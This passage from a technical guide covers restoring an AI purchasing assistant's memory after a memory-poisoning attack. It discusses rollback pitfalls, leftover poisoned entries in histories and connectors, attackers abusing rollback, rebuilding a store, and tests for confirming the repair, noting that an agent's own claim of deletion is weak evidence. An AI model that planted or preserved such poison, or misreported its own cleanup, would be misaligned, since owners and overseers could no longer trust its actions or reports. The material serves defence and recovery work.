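Rolling back memory can lead the assistant to repeat a payment. Suppose it paid an invoice on day 70 and saved a note about it. The day 28 state doesn't contain that note, so if the invoice is still in the mailbox, the assistant may pay it again. Selective replay can cause the same problem if it repeats a tool call that places an order. Wang and colleagues point out that their method can't undo irreversible effects on the outside world, and that repeating such an action safely requires a tool that can be reset or an action that compensates for it.

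The owner should have the assistant read payment and order records from the accounts system rather than from its memory. Each payment should carry a unique reference so the payment system can reject duplicates. Orders already placed with the favoured supplier remain valid after the rollback, so someone has to decide which to cancel.

Restoring the day 28 settings may revive outdated permissions, such as approval rights for someone who left the company on day 50 or access to an account that has since been closed. The current settings may also be wrong, because an attacker could have added a permission during the suspect window. Until someone has checked the differences, the assistant should have only the permissions that appear in both versions.

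The false preference may still exist outside the restored memory, in the budgeting agent's notes or an open session. It may also remain in conversation histories, which are easy to overlook. Letta's background process, for example, could extract it again from a recent conversation the night after a rollback. The owner should quarantine the histories from the suspect period before restarting any such process.

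Deletion commands can also fail without warning. For example, deleting an entry by ID has no effect with Munirathinam's connector for Cognee. His recovery tool hides entries by default so that the owner can restore them. This is useful during an investigation, but the poison stays in the database until someone permanently deletes it. Commands can also affect more entries than intended. With three of the software's five connectors, an expiry command without conditions applies to every entry.

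*Always-On Agents* treats rollback as a new target for attackers. Someone who can trigger a rollback could restore the day 56 state, which contains the false note, or undo a restriction added after the incident. A rollback should therefore require a second person's approval, and the agent should not be able to start one.

### When there is no verified state

If the owner has no verified state, or finds that every verified state contains the poison, it is safer to start again with an empty store. The most recent snapshot without visible symptoms is a poor substitute for a verified state, because nobody has checked the rest of it.

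1. Keep the old memory as read-only evidence where the assistant can't search it.
2. Reinstall the agent's software, and write new instruction files and settings from approved documents.
3. Load the purchasing policy, contracts and delivery records from the company's own systems.
4. Let the assistant resume limited work, with a person approving its orders.
5. Readmit useful old entries one by one, each with evidence from outside the memory.

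In step 5, the reviewer should write a new entry from the evidence instead of copying the old one. If an old entry says that a supplier delivers within three days and never needs comparing, the delivery records support only the first half, so the new entry should keep only that half. Rewriting also handles the mixed entries that every automatic method in Munirathinam's test failed on, provided the reviewer's evidence is sound.

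Agreement between old entries doesn't count as evidence, since one false document may have produced them all. The reviewer should look at entries on the same subject together, in case the poison is spread over several. Some useful observations, such as a note that one supplier is slow to answer emails, will have no outside evidence. The owner can leave these out and let the assistant learn them again, or label them so that the assistant can't use them to justify an order.

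This takes longer than an ordinary review. If it takes three minutes to find and check the evidence for each entry, the assistant's 600 lasting entries would take 30 hours. The retrieval log shows which entries the assistant used most. Those are a sensible place to start, though frequent use isn't evidence that an entry is true.

### Tests for a claim that the store is clean

An agent's message that it has deleted the poison is weak evidence that the memory is clean. *MemSecBench* doesn't count such a message, or even a deletion command, as proof of repair. It compares the stored contents before and after the attempted repair. Someone who didn't carry out the restoration should make the same comparison before the agent gets its tools back.

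| Test | The restoration passes if |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Every entry kept from the verified state matches its signed hash, or every entry in a rebuilt store has a trusted source |
| Complete accounting | Every entry from the suspect window has a recorded decision and a reason |
| Search for remnants | No active copy or paraphrase of the poison remains in the memory, index, instructions, settings or connected agents |
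| Repeat of the bad action | The agent behaves correctly on the original request and on variations of it |
| Second exposure | Reading the original source again doesn't bring the bad behaviour back, even in a later session |
| Useful memory | The agent still knows a list of important facts that someone chose before the repair |
| Outside effects | A trial run repeats no payment or order, and uses no cancelled permission |

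For the purchasing assistant, reviewers might readmit 370 of the 376 lasting entries from the suspect window and reject 6, leaving out the other 1,504 entries because they were short-lived. The store should then contain 594 entries, made up of the 370 readmitted and the 224 lasting entries from day 28, plus any newly requested information. If it contains 600, someone has to explain where the other six came from.

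Trying to repeat the bad action may take more test runs than the snapshot search did. Three runs were enough in that search, where the poison appeared in 80% of runs. A weakened remnant might appear in only 10% of runs, in which case three runs would miss it 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. The variations should include month-end orders and other special occasions.

Owners are most likely to skip the second exposure test because they have already blocked the supplier's document by then. But the same claim could arrive in a different file. The tester should unblock the document in the isolated environment, let the assistant read it, and place an order in a new session. If the assistant again orders without comparing quotes, the owner has removed the poisoned memory but not fixed the weakness that let it in.
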